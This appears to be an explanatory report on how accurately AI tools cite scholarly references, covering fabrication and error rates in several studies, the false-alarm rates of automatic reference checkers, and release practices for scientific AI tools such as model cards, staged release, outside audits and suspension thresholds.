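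The University of Washington reports that GPT-4o without retrieval fabricated 78% to 90% of its references. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) gives a range of 78% to 98% for the models without retrieval, with the worst rates in biomedicine. The team found no fabricated references from either version of OpenScholar in computer science or biomedicine.

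Linardon's team had found that GPT-4o fabricated only 19.9% of its references on three mental disorders. The difference probably comes mostly from the questions, since ScholarQABench asks about specialised and often recent research. The rate of nine in ten on ScholarQABench does not apply to every request.

The most informative comparison is between GPT-4o alone and GPT-4o inside OpenScholar, because the underlying model is the same. Asai reports that the citation F1 score on the computer science questions rose from 0.1 to 39.5 out of 100. The gain is large, but 39.5 is still low. Even with nearly all the invented papers gone, many statements lacked adequate support or had citations that did not back them.

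Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring. The University of Washington also reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts did, so experts' answers may also score well below 100 on this kind of measure.

Sixteen scientists then compared the systems' answers with those written by PhD students and postdocs:

| System | How often scientists preferred it to the human answer |
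|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 8 billion parameters | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% |
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |

The 51% preference for OpenScholar is close to a tie. The preferences are also weak evidence about citations, because the scientists mainly liked the breadth and depth of OpenScholar's answers. Times Higher Education reports that those answers averaged 1,447 words in one version and 706 in the other, while the human answers averaged 424. It would be useful to know whether experts would still prefer OpenScholar if the answers were the same length.

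Asai writes that the smaller version stays grounded in real papers "by construction", but notes in the same post that the model sometimes cites from memory a paper the system never retrieved. Such a paper may not exist. In one example, the model cited "Si et al." this way. The public demo shows these citations without a link, so an attentive reader can spot them, but someone who copies the text into a document would lose that clue.

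OpenScholar also tends to miss original sources, and may cite a later paper that mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it. Its index contains only open-access papers, which weakens it in fields where most journals charge for access. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes a successor, DR Tulu, that searches in several steps and writes longer reports.

### The right paper with the wrong details

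A model can find the right paper and still get its reference wrong. To measure this, Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for their BibTeX entries. BibTeX is the plain-text format in which LaTeX users store references, with a labelled field for each detail. All three models could search the web, and did so for 97.4% of the requests.

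Since every request named a real paper, the study mostly measures erroneous references. The researchers compared up to nine fields in each entry with database records:

| Result | What it means | Share of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees with the record of any published version | 83.6% |
| Missing | The model left out a detail that the record contains | 10.1% |
| Partly correct | Overlaps with the record, such as a shortened journal name | 3.5% |
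| Fabricated | An invented value | 1.8% |
| Substituted | A value from a different work or the wrong version | 1.0% |

Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The share was 60% to 68% for popular papers, depending on the model, and 23% to 39% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for popular papers to 41.4% for recent ones.

Consulting more sources did not guarantee a better entry. Gemini retrieved a median of eight sources per request and got 88.9% of fields right, while GPT-5 retrieved a median of 50 and got 81.4% right. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that models often find the paper and then write its details from memory instead of copying them, but they could not confirm this because the search services do not show where each detail came from.

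The scoring behind the 50.9% was too lenient in one way and too strict in another. It checked only the first author's surname, so an entry with invented co-authors could pass. When the researchers required every surname to match, author accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, although part of that drop came from formatting, such as accents and multi-word surnames. But many of the title errors were minor differences that would not stop anyone from finding the paper.

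To correct the entries, the researchers built clibib, a small program that fetches database records through the server behind Zotero, a free reference manager. They tried it in two ways. In the *single-stage* version, the model could call clibib while it was searching and writing. The *two-stage* version separated the work:

1. The model wrote an entry using web search, as before.
2. A program looked up the paper with clibib and checked that the titles were similar enough.
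3. The model received both entries and replaced its own details with the database's, keeping its own only where the database had none.

| Model | Fields correct with web search only | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% |

With the two-stage version, 78.3% of entries were fully correct, and errors were introduced into 0.8% of the fields that had been right. The single-stage version, which the researchers tested on GPT-5 and Claude, introduced errors into 4.8% of such fields. They conclude that separating the search from the revision works better than asking the model to do both at once.

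The comparison behind that conclusion mixes the benefit of separating the steps with the benefit of knowing which paper to look up. According to the published algorithm, the two-stage lookup starts from the benchmark's own information about the paper, using its web address or DOI where available. In the single-stage version, the model had to find these itself. The 78.3% result would therefore not always hold when a scientist asks for a paper by title.

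The test also uses Zotero's server both to correct the entries and to supply many of the right answers, which could inflate the gains. Rao and Callison-Burch checked for this by looking only at the three fields where they had compared records with another database. The gain in those fields was larger, at 9.8 percentage points instead of 8.0, so the overlap probably does not explain the improvement.

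Exporting an entry directly from a database is simpler and may work even better when the database holds the paper. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a test by Szeider on 104 computer science papers, in which direct export from DBLP gave 82.7% perfect entries, compared with 28.2% for a model searching the web. There is little reason to have a language model rewrite a record once software has found the correct one.

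### Whether the cited source supports the claim

An accurate reference can still accompany a false claim. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SourceCheckup, a program that tests for this in medical answers. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a medical forum on Reddit. Five systems answered the questions and listed web pages as sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into separate statements and compared each one with every source in the answer.

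When the models had no web access, only 40% to 70% of the web addresses they gave were valid. GPT-4 with Bing search did not invent addresses, but about 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it listed. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

The scoring was lenient because a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one the model had cited for something else. The judge, GPT-4, was also a language model. It agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of the 284 statement-source pairs they reviewed. The 12% disagreement could move the 30% figure by several points in either direction, but it could not plausibly account for all of it.

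The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models and 800 questions. GPT-4o with web search did about as badly as GPT-4 had, with roughly 30% of its statements unsupported.

More searching does not necessarily improve citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. Their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider's models scored lowest on whether those pages supported the stated facts. When the agents searched more deeply, factual accuracy fell while the scores for working links and relevance stayed stable. A reader who checks only that a link opens a page on the right subject could easily miss an unsupported claim.

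Citation scores depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results from two other tests. On DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests differ in how they divide a report into claims, how hard the questions are and how much support they require, so averaging their results would be meaningless.

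Retrieval reduces fabricated references far more than it reduces unsupported citations. Search removed most of the faulty references in Fan's experiment, and OpenScholar's team found no invented papers in two fields. But unsupported claims remained common in nearly all the tests, and Rao and Callison-Burch found errors in about half the entries. Users of search-based tools should therefore spend less time looking for invented titles and more time reading the cited papers.

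Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Med-V1* that checking only whether cited papers exist can miss most unsupported claims. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions in seven citation formats, then looked up each citation in PubMed. When the models cited only PubMed identifiers, every number led to a real paper. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so an invented number usually belongs to some paper. But the papers did not support 96.3% of GPT-4o's claims and 85.7% of GPT-5's.

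Across five ordinary reference styles, 45% to 83% of citations led to a PubMed record, and roughly half of those records supported the claim. Jin and colleagues count every failed lookup as a fabrication. This probably overstates the number of invented papers, because the success rate varied greatly with reference style and the lookup service may have handled some styles better.

Med-V1 is a small model that judges whether a paper's title and abstract support a claim. When run on 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines from 2015 to 2025, it flagged about 2,700 (5%) as contradicting their source. Two people reviewed 100 of these flags and confirmed 32. In one confirmed case, a guideline said that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit over that period.

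The other 68 flags included errors by the model, badly worded claims and cases where the abstract lacked information that the full paper might contain. People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. When three trained annotators separately judged 100 other pairs as supporting, neutral or contradicting, each matched the consensus they later reached on only 73 to 78. A checker for unsupported citations is therefore useful for choosing what to read, but an editor could not fairly rely on it to accuse an author.

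*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. For example, a small trial in young men may fully support the sentence that cites it and still be a poor basis for treating an elderly woman.

### How well automatic checkers work

Whether a paper exists should be easier to check than whether it supports a claim, but the results depend on the details of the matching. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a free checker on the website AtomGPT. A language model splits each reference into fields, and the software then searches Semantic Scholar for similar papers. It scores each candidate as

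*S* = 0.60*t* + 0.25*a* + 0.15*j*

where *t*, *a* and *j* measure the agreement of the title, authors and journal on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more counts as verified, 60 to 79 as partial, and anything lower as likely hallucinated.

Suppose a reference has a real paper's title and journal but invented authors. It scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, which is partial. But if the software fails to extract the authors, it uses the title score in their place, and the same reference scores 60 + 25 + 15 = 100 and passes as verified. In the test, the software extracted authors from only 78 of the 100 references.

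Those 100 references were the ones GPTZero had confirmed as hallucinated in NeurIPS papers. The checker labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified. It therefore caught 94% if a partial match counts as a warning and 66% if it does not. It detected them mainly through author names, since many of the invented titles closely resembled real ones.

The test included no correct references, so it could not measure false alarms. A program that flagged every reference would have scored 100%. Neralla and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that Semantic Scholar sometimes returns nothing when it is overloaded, which gives a reference a score of zero. A real paper could therefore look fabricated.

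Badalova and Mayr did include real references. They ran five checkers on 104 references from three documents, after verifying each one by hand. Of these, 33 were problematic and 71 were sound:

| Checker | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 (51%) | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 (48%) | 48% |
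| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 (39%) | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 (75%) | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 (28%) | 47% |

The checkers that caught the most problems also raised many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr blame faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete databases, sensitivity to formatting and difficult set-up. HalRef is designed for papers in the two-column layout of the ACL conferences, so it may do better on those than it did in this test.

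The exact percentages would probably differ for other documents, because 26 of the 33 problematic references came from a single one. "Problematic" also included references with wrong DOIs or mismatched journals, not just fabricated ones. Careful title matching can do far better, since it raised very few false alarms in Xu's experiment.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when fabricated references are rare. Take 10,000 references of which 30 are fabricated, close to the rate that Zhao's team estimated for PubMed Central. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones:

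| | Fabricated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 27 | About 100 | About 127 |
| Not flagged | 3 | About 9,870 | About 9,873 |

Only 27 of the 127 flags (21%) are correct. If the fabrication rate were 1.91%, as Zhao's team estimated for SSRN, the same checker would raise about 270 flags, and 64% of them would be correct. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct in a collection where fabricated references are common. It is also more likely to be correct in a paper with several flags, as Sakai and colleagues found in conference papers, because accidental mismatches rarely occur several times in the same paper.

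Nearly a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test set were problematic, which makes the checkers look better in this respect than they would in ordinary use. If RefChecker wrongly flagged half the sound references in the 10,000 above, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms while finding about 29 fabricated references.

The checker in the example is still worth using. Looking up all 10,000 references by hand at one minute each would take about 167 hours, but looking up only the 127 it flags would take just over two. The checker would miss three fabricated references, a number most editors would accept.

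If a tool wrongly flags 1% of genuine references, a journal that automatically rejected every flagged paper would turn away about 39% of papers with 50 genuine references (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, assuming that the errors are independent). Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 5%.

İlter's corrected audit of AI surveys shows the same arithmetic with real data. Before any human review, the software classed 49 of 9,281 references as missing from the indexes or as carrying another work's identifier. Only five of the 49 were fabricated. The software had classed the other eight fabricated references as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. İlter had to examine 326 references to find all 13.

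### Books, other languages and unindexed sources

False alarms affect some authors more than others. A checker can confirm only what its databases contain, and those databases cover recent English-language articles best. HalluCiteChecker, for instance, searches the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, which mainly cover language technology, preprints and computer science, respectively. A correct reference to a history book would probably have no match in any of them.

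Books are hard even for checkers with wider coverage. Many older books have no DOI, a chapter may appear only inside the record for the whole book, and different editions have different years and publishers.

References to works in other languages can also fail to match, because an author may translate a title into English while the index holds the original, or two systems may spell the same Russian or Arabic name differently. The *Nature* reporters could not resolve some cases involving such references. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even accents and the prefixes of Irish surnames could stop correct names from matching.

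Theses, technical reports, software and web pages often have no entry in a scholarly index. Zhao and colleagues also found this to be a common cause of false alarms. In İlter's surveys, 340 references were to such material, 26 times the number of fabricated ones. The automatic rules recognised 261 of them, but the other 79 had to be identified during the review.

New papers are also harder to find because indexes take time to add them. When Rao and Callison-Burch's models called clibib, it found no record for 14.7% of requests about recent papers, compared with 9.2% for older papers with few citations. The failure rate was 18.2% in AI, where many workshop papers lack a DOI, and 2.8% in quantum computing.

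None of these tests gives a separate false-alarm rate for books or for works in other languages, so they don't show how much worse the problem is for a historian than for a chemist. A developer could measure the difference by running a checker on a few thousand verified references and reporting the results by type and language. In the meantime, İlter's audit offers a partial remedy. It recorded "not found" separately from "not checked" and from web pages and software, and never treated a failed search as evidence that a work did not exist. An editor who received results in that form could ask the author for a scan of a book's title page before suspecting fabrication.

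## Evaluation and release practices for scientific AI tools

Retrieval removes most fabricated references, but wrong details and unsupported claims remain, and automatic checkers raise false alarms. A developer who uses both still has to decide how reliable a tool must be before release, who should get it first and when to take it down. AI researchers have published proposals on these questions since 2018. Most of the proposals concern bias, misuse or catastrophe, so applying them to reference errors takes some inference.

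### Where the release norms came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each model. The proposal was a response to faults that people had found only after release, such as face-recognition products that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. A model card lists intended uses, unsuitable uses, test results for different groups and conditions, and an address for questions.

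In Galactica's model card, on Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page, the developers cited Mitchell's proposal and named researchers who study language models as the main intended users. They followed the proposed format but left out the error rates scientists need, although they had already counted hallucinated citations for a smaller model.

Staged release became widely known through GPT-2, an early general language model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest nine months later, because it feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news or spam. In between, four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with OpenAI, and the company monitored online forums and found very few signs of misuse. This doesn't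 show that the delay prevented any misuse, and two groups of students had replicated the model in the meantime.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size because it considered the smaller versions less dangerous. That approach would backfire for a citation tool, since smaller models usually fabricate more references. The developer of such a tool should first release its best version to a small number of users.

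Later proposals filled in other parts of the process:

- *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release.
- Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Greater openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit but harder for its developer to control.
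- In a letter after Galactica's withdrawal, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng called for limited-access trials to test whether a product is useful and how to reduce its harms.
- O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, asked developers to decide in advance what would make them restrict or shut down a model. They were concerned with catastrophes that could kill millions of people.
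- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drawn up a long list of suggested actions for organisations that build or use generative AI, several of which bear on references.

The table below separates these sources' proposals from what the evidence on references adds. The entries in the last column are inferences, which the sources beside them do not necessarily endorse.

| Practice | Published proposal | Inference for references |
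|---|---|---|
| Test in the conditions of use | NIST | Include requests for which the search finds nothing |
| Report the three kinds of error separately | None of the general proposals above | The whole practice |
| Break down the results | Mitchell and colleagues | Use field, age of the paper and obscurity |
| Give credit for abstaining | Kalai and colleagues | Publish the refusal rate beside the fabrication rate |
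| Allow outside audits | NIST; *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* | Audit the finished tool as well as the model |
| Claim only what the tests support | Mitchell and colleagues; NIST | Apply this to advertising too |
| Show the record behind each reference | Xu and colleagues | Withhold or mark references with no matching record |
| Release in stages | Solaiman and colleagues; Ng | Stage by number of scientists |
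| Provide a route for reporting errors | Mitchell and colleagues; NIST | Publish the confirmed cases |
| Set conditions for suspension in advance | O'Brien and colleagues | Use a fabrication rate as the trigger |

### Testing the tool as scientists will use it

NIST advises developers to measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, and not to extrapolate from narrow or anecdotal tests. For a citation tool, this means testing the version on sale, with its search function, on the kinds of requests scientists make and with reference lists as long as those they ask for. Strong evidence supports this approach. In Fan's experiment, for example, search removed most of the faulty references, so a test of the model alone is a poor guide to how the product performs.

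The test should also include requests for which the search returns nothing, because that is when a model is most likely to fall back on memory.

Frequent product updates may soon make any test out of date, so developers could rerun part of it automatically after every update. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that its software checks references in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. Fast checks can miss a lot, as this one did in Badalova and Mayr's comparison, so developers would still need people to check a sample of references after major changes, including some that the software had passed.

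### Separate figures for the three kinds of error

Suppose a tool supplies 1,000 references, of which five are fabricated. Of the 995 references to real works, 100 have wrong details. Reviewers then read the sources for 400 citations of real works and find that in 80 cases the source doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

| Error | Count | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 5 | 1,000 references | 0.5% |
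| Erroneous references | 100 | 995 references to real works | 10.1% |
| Unsupported citations | 80 | 400 citations that reviewers read | 20% |

The developer could truthfully advertise that 99.5% of the references were real, even though a fifth of the citations did not support the text. A single combined error rate, like the one in Seifi and Seyfi's test, would also mislead, because it would give a wrong page number the same weight as an invented paper.

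The rate of unsupported citations takes the longest to measure. At ten minutes per citation, reading 400 sources takes about 67 hours. But the sample can be fairly small because this kind of error is common. If 80 of 400 citations are unsupported, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 24%, which is precise enough to justify advising users to read the sources.

People disagree about what counts as support, so a developer might fear that a critic could get a different number from the same data. That is a good reason to publish the reviewers' instructions and how often they agreed, rather than publish nothing, especially as unsupported citations are the main problem left once a tool has search. Where a developer cannot measure a risk, NIST suggests documenting the risk and explaining why it can't be measured.

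### Results by field and obscurity

Mitchell and colleagues proposed reporting results separately for every relevant group or condition, and for combinations of them. They compared this with American drug trials, for which the FDA has required results by age, race and gender since 1998. For model-generated references, the relevant conditions are the field, the age of the cited papers and how well known the topic is. In Linardon's test, for example, GPT-4o did far worse on lesser-known disorders than on depression.

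An average fabrication rate can overstate the risk for users asking about familiar topics and understate it for users asking about obscure ones. Suppose 80% of requests concern familiar topics, where 0.1% of references are fabricated, and 20% concern obscure ones, where the rate is 2%. The overall rate is 0.48%. At that rate, a list of 40 references would have an 18% chance of containing at least one fabrication. The actual chance is 4% on a familiar topic and 55% on an obscure one.

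Testing each category separately takes more work, because each needs its own sample. A developer who can test only a few categories should sample more heavily from recent and little-cited work, where most of the errors are, and then weight the results by actual use to get the overall rate. The model card should state the weights, since a chemistry department and a medical library would need different ones.

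### How many references to test

If a fraction *p* of references are fabricated and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a list of *k* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 40 references and a fabrication rate of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At 0.1% it is about 4%.

Showing that a rate is this low takes a large test. Suppose a developer checks *n* references and finds no fabrications. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the chance of such a clean result at rate *p* must be no more than 5%, so

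(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Fabrication rate | Chance of at least one in 40 references | References to test, with none fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 18% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by a fabrication rate gives roughly the number of references that must be checked, with no fabrications found, to rule out that rate. Finding no fabrications among 100 references rules out only rates above about 3%.

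The test can also fail a good tool. A tool with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no fabrications in 2,995 references. Even at 0.01%, about one tool in four would fail. A developer who expects an occasional error should plan a larger sample that allows for it. About 4,700 references with at most one fabrication would support the same claim, as would about 6,300 with at most two. The developer has to set the sample size beforehand, because adding references until the result looks good makes the stated confidence false.

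References in the same answer are not fully independent, because a model that doesn't know a topic may invent several at once. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of references per answer and *r* measures how alike they are. With 40 references per answer and a modest *r* of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, which raises the number of references the test needs from 3,000 to nearly 9,000. Taking one reference from each of 3,000 separate requests avoids the correction. The 33% in the table is also too high for real lists with the same average rate, because clustering concentrates the fabrications in fewer lists.

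The 0.1% target is an example, not an established standard. It is strict compared with most published tests, but a tool that copies every reference from a database could meet it. At that rate, a million papers with 40 references each would still contain about 40,000 fabricated references if nobody checked them.

### Credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer, so that it guesses only when it is confident enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* develops this proposal and tests it on 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, the researchers had four models answer each question twice, compare the answers and decline to respond if they were inconsistent.

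Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard made every model look worse. When the instructions stated that a wrong answer would cost one point, it made every model look better:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score with a stated one-point penalty, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
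| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was three or nine points, so a program that always declined to answer would have scored higher.

The experiment used general factual questions and did not retrain any model. The paper also acknowledges that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on training. It found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" when uncertain cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

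A fair objection to rewarding refusals is that a tool that declines too often is useless. In Topaz's test of 26 models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave about 2.8 fewer fabricated references per hundred requests than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but over 45 fewer real ones. If a real reference earns one point and a refusal earns none, Opus 4.8 scores higher only when the penalty for a fabricated reference is more than about 16 points (45 ÷ 2.8).

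How much harm a false reference does depends on the user. Someone who looks up every reference loses about a minute on a false one, while someone who publishes it may face a retraction. Developers should therefore report how often a tool gives false references and how often it withholds real ones, and could let users choose how cautious the tool is.

### Outside audits

NIST recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system, with more thorough evaluation for greater risks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. The board is meant to protect auditors who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

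Outside evaluation has been important for scientific AI tools. Beel's team found serious faults in Sakana's AI Scientist that the company's own evaluation had not made clear, and outside researchers produced most of the known fabrication rates for commercial models.

Developers reasonably worry that outside audits are expensive for a small laboratory that gives its software away, and that a company might tune its product to a known set of questions. But an auditor who counts fabricated references needs only a paying customer's access, not the weights or training data, and a university library could do the work in a few weeks. To prevent tuning, the auditor should write new questions each time and publish the old ones. Auditors who sell reference checkers have a commercial interest in finding problems, so they should publish the references they flag for others to check.

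### Claims no broader than the tests

Mitchell and colleagues want each model card to list unsuitable uses, much like the warning labels on food and toys. NIST asks developers to document how far their results apply beyond the conditions they tested. A claim that meets both requests might read: "In tests in June, the model fabricated none of 3,000 references on biomedical topics. We have not tested books, law or sources in languages other than English."

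Limiting what a company promises about a model works even on people who never open the model card, and it gives journalists and buyers a specific claim to check. A company might reasonably doubt that anyone would read the card, since Meta's four disclaimers did not stop people from trusting Galactica's output. But those disclaimers accompanied a promise of relevant references, which was what attracted users.

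### Showing a record for each reference

Xu and colleagues advise developers to draw references from verified sources and to show users which content the tool retrieved and which it generated. They also recommend a field for evidence, such as a DOI, web address or database number, and a prompt to verify the references before finalising a document.

A stricter version, inferred from the evidence, would show a reference only if its title, authors and year match a database record. The tool should then copy the record instead of letting the model rewrite it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) warns that a fabricated citation with a working link and familiar author names can pass a superficial inspection, and Jin's test showed that a working PubMed number is not enough either.

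Hiding every reference without an index record would penalise historians, who cite many books, and anyone who works with theses or sources in other languages. The better choice is to show those references with a label such as "no record found" and let the user confirm them. A developer could block only recent journal articles that have no record, since the indexes cover recent articles well.

A user may take a tick beside a reference to mean that the paper supports the sentence, so labelling the reference "record found" is safer than labelling it "verified".

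The label should also stay with the reference when a user exports it. *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out that reference managers store the details they receive without checking them, so nothing distinguishes a false entry from a real one. A tool could record the date and result of its lookup in the note field of the BibTeX entry.

### Staged release to working scientists

Developers could release a citation tool first to about 50 scientists from different fields, then to several hundred, and only then to the public. If each of the first 50 asked for three lists of 20 references, the tool would produce 3,000 references on questions scientists really ask. Galactica's team had hoped to learn from the public demo what scientists would ask, and they would have learned this from a staged trial with much less exposure.

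The main evidence for staged release is that early users find problems developers miss, as Galactica's users did within hours. This evidence supports testing in general more strongly than it supports staged release, because no one has compared a staged and an unstaged release of the same scientific tool.

Critics can also object that a trial favours well-connected universities and delays a useful product. Solaiman warns that closed releases concentrate power in a few large companies, and that serious research between stages usually takes weeks or months, sometimes years. Counting fabricated references is much quicker than studying social effects, so a trial of a few weeks may be enough. An open application process, or an independent board to choose the participants, would reduce favouritism.

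Experts in a field also notice errors that a first-year student would miss, so the trial should include some students and people working outside their speciality. The developer should check the references instead of relying on participants to report errors.

A staged release works only if the developer keeps control of the model. Solaiman notes that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its first limited release.

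### A public route for reporting errors

Mitchell and colleagues suggested that model cards include an address for feedback. NIST goes further and recommends user feedback procedures with some means of recourse, and a minimum set of details for each incident report, including the system, the date, what happened and who was affected. Visitors to Galactica's site had no way to report a false result there, and FDA staff described Elsa's errors to reporters.

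User reports cannot be used to estimate a fabrication rate, because people report only the errors they notice, and a product with more users will attract more complaints. They are more useful for finding patterns, such as many faulty references on one disease. Some reports will be wrong or malicious, but staff can usually check whether a cited paper exists in about a minute.

Publishing a list of confirmed fabricated references would let journals and authors recognise repeats immediately. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), Xu's team found the same fabricated reference in 16 independent papers. The developer of a hosted tool could also notify everyone who had exported a confirmed fabricated reference, but this requires keeping records that some users would prefer the developer not to have.

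A company might worry that the list would embarrass it while more secretive competitors looked better. This disincentive is the best argument for requiring such lists from every company as a condition of purchase.

### Conditions for suspension

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set thresholds, decide who has the authority to act and prepare alternatives for customers before anything goes wrong. NIST similarly suggests making minimum performance thresholds part of the decision to deploy. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy measures, reproduces the NIST passage. Neither proposal gives a numerical threshold for reference accuracy.

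A developer that allows at most 0.1% of references to be fabricated could check 3,000 references from ordinary use each month and suspend reference writing if eight or more are fabricated. A tool exactly at the limit would average three fabricated references a month, and chance would trigger the rule in about 1% of months. If the rate rose to 0.5%, the average would be 15 and the rule would trigger in about 98% of months. The developer would have to choose the references at random and check them by hand or with a very reliable program.

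Suspension need not mean shutting everything down. O'Brien's team describes five kinds of restriction, and each has an equivalent for references:

| Type of restriction | Possible use in a citation tool |
|---|---|
| By user | Limit access to the trial group again |
| By amount of use | Shorten the longest list the tool will write |
| By feature | Allow only references copied from a database |
| By purpose | Switch off a field with a high error rate |
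| Shutdown | Take the whole tool offline |

Restricting a feature will usually be the best first step, since a tool that invents references may still be good at explaining a statistical test. Shutting the tool down completely also harms other researchers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that shutdown conflicts with the need for stable models in reproducible research, because no one can rerun an experiment on a withdrawn model. A developer could reduce this harm by keeping a frozen version available to researchers with clear warnings.

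O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws its product may fall behind a less careful competitor. A company that publishes its conditions for withdrawal in advance still faces that pressure, but ignoring those conditions would be more embarrassing.

### Why withdrawing weights is different

A developer can switch off a demo but cannot recall open weights. Solaiman's levels of access help to show what it can take back in each case:

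| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read an announcement, at most | Everything |
| Staged | Use whatever the current stage provides | Depends on whether a stage includes the weights |
| Hosted | Type requests on a web page | All access |
| Through an API (a connection for other software) | Build the model into their own programs | All access, though those programs may stop working |
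| Downloadable | Run and modify their own copies | Only the official download |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and code | Only the official download |

A staged release is not necessarily reversible. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 one size at a time, and if it had found a fault during the second stage, it could not have recalled the first version.

Meta released Galactica as both a hosted demo and downloadable weights. The change log on Hugging Face shows that Omar Sanseviero disabled the box for trying the model on its page there on 18 November 2022, the day after Meta closed its own demo. Researchers later used the weights to build a chemistry model, listed on Hugging Face as *LlaSMol Galactica 6.7B*, which they described in a 2024 paper. Withdrawing the demo did not affect that work, which shows that the open weights had scientific value beyond the purpose Meta had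 advertised.

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Developers of these models can still test more before publishing, including with search switched off, since people who download a model may run it that way. They can also supply a reference checker with the weights and turn it on by default. Users can remove the checker, but it would still help because most people keep default settings.

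### Who should answer for a false reference

The case for holding users responsible is that authors choose the tool, know their subject and sign the finished paper. 李 and 梅 report that *PNAS*'s rules make authors fully responsible for AI-generated content and for checking it. A developer never sees the final manuscript and cannot know whether the author followed the warnings. If authors could blame the developer for errors, they would have less reason to check the tool's output.

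Careless citation is also older than chatbots, so it would be odd to blame software for the habit. *sciwrite-lint* cites a 2003 study in which Simkin and Roychowdhury traced repeated misprints and estimated that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original. Misprints are indirect evidence, since an author may read a paper and still copy its entry from someone else's list.

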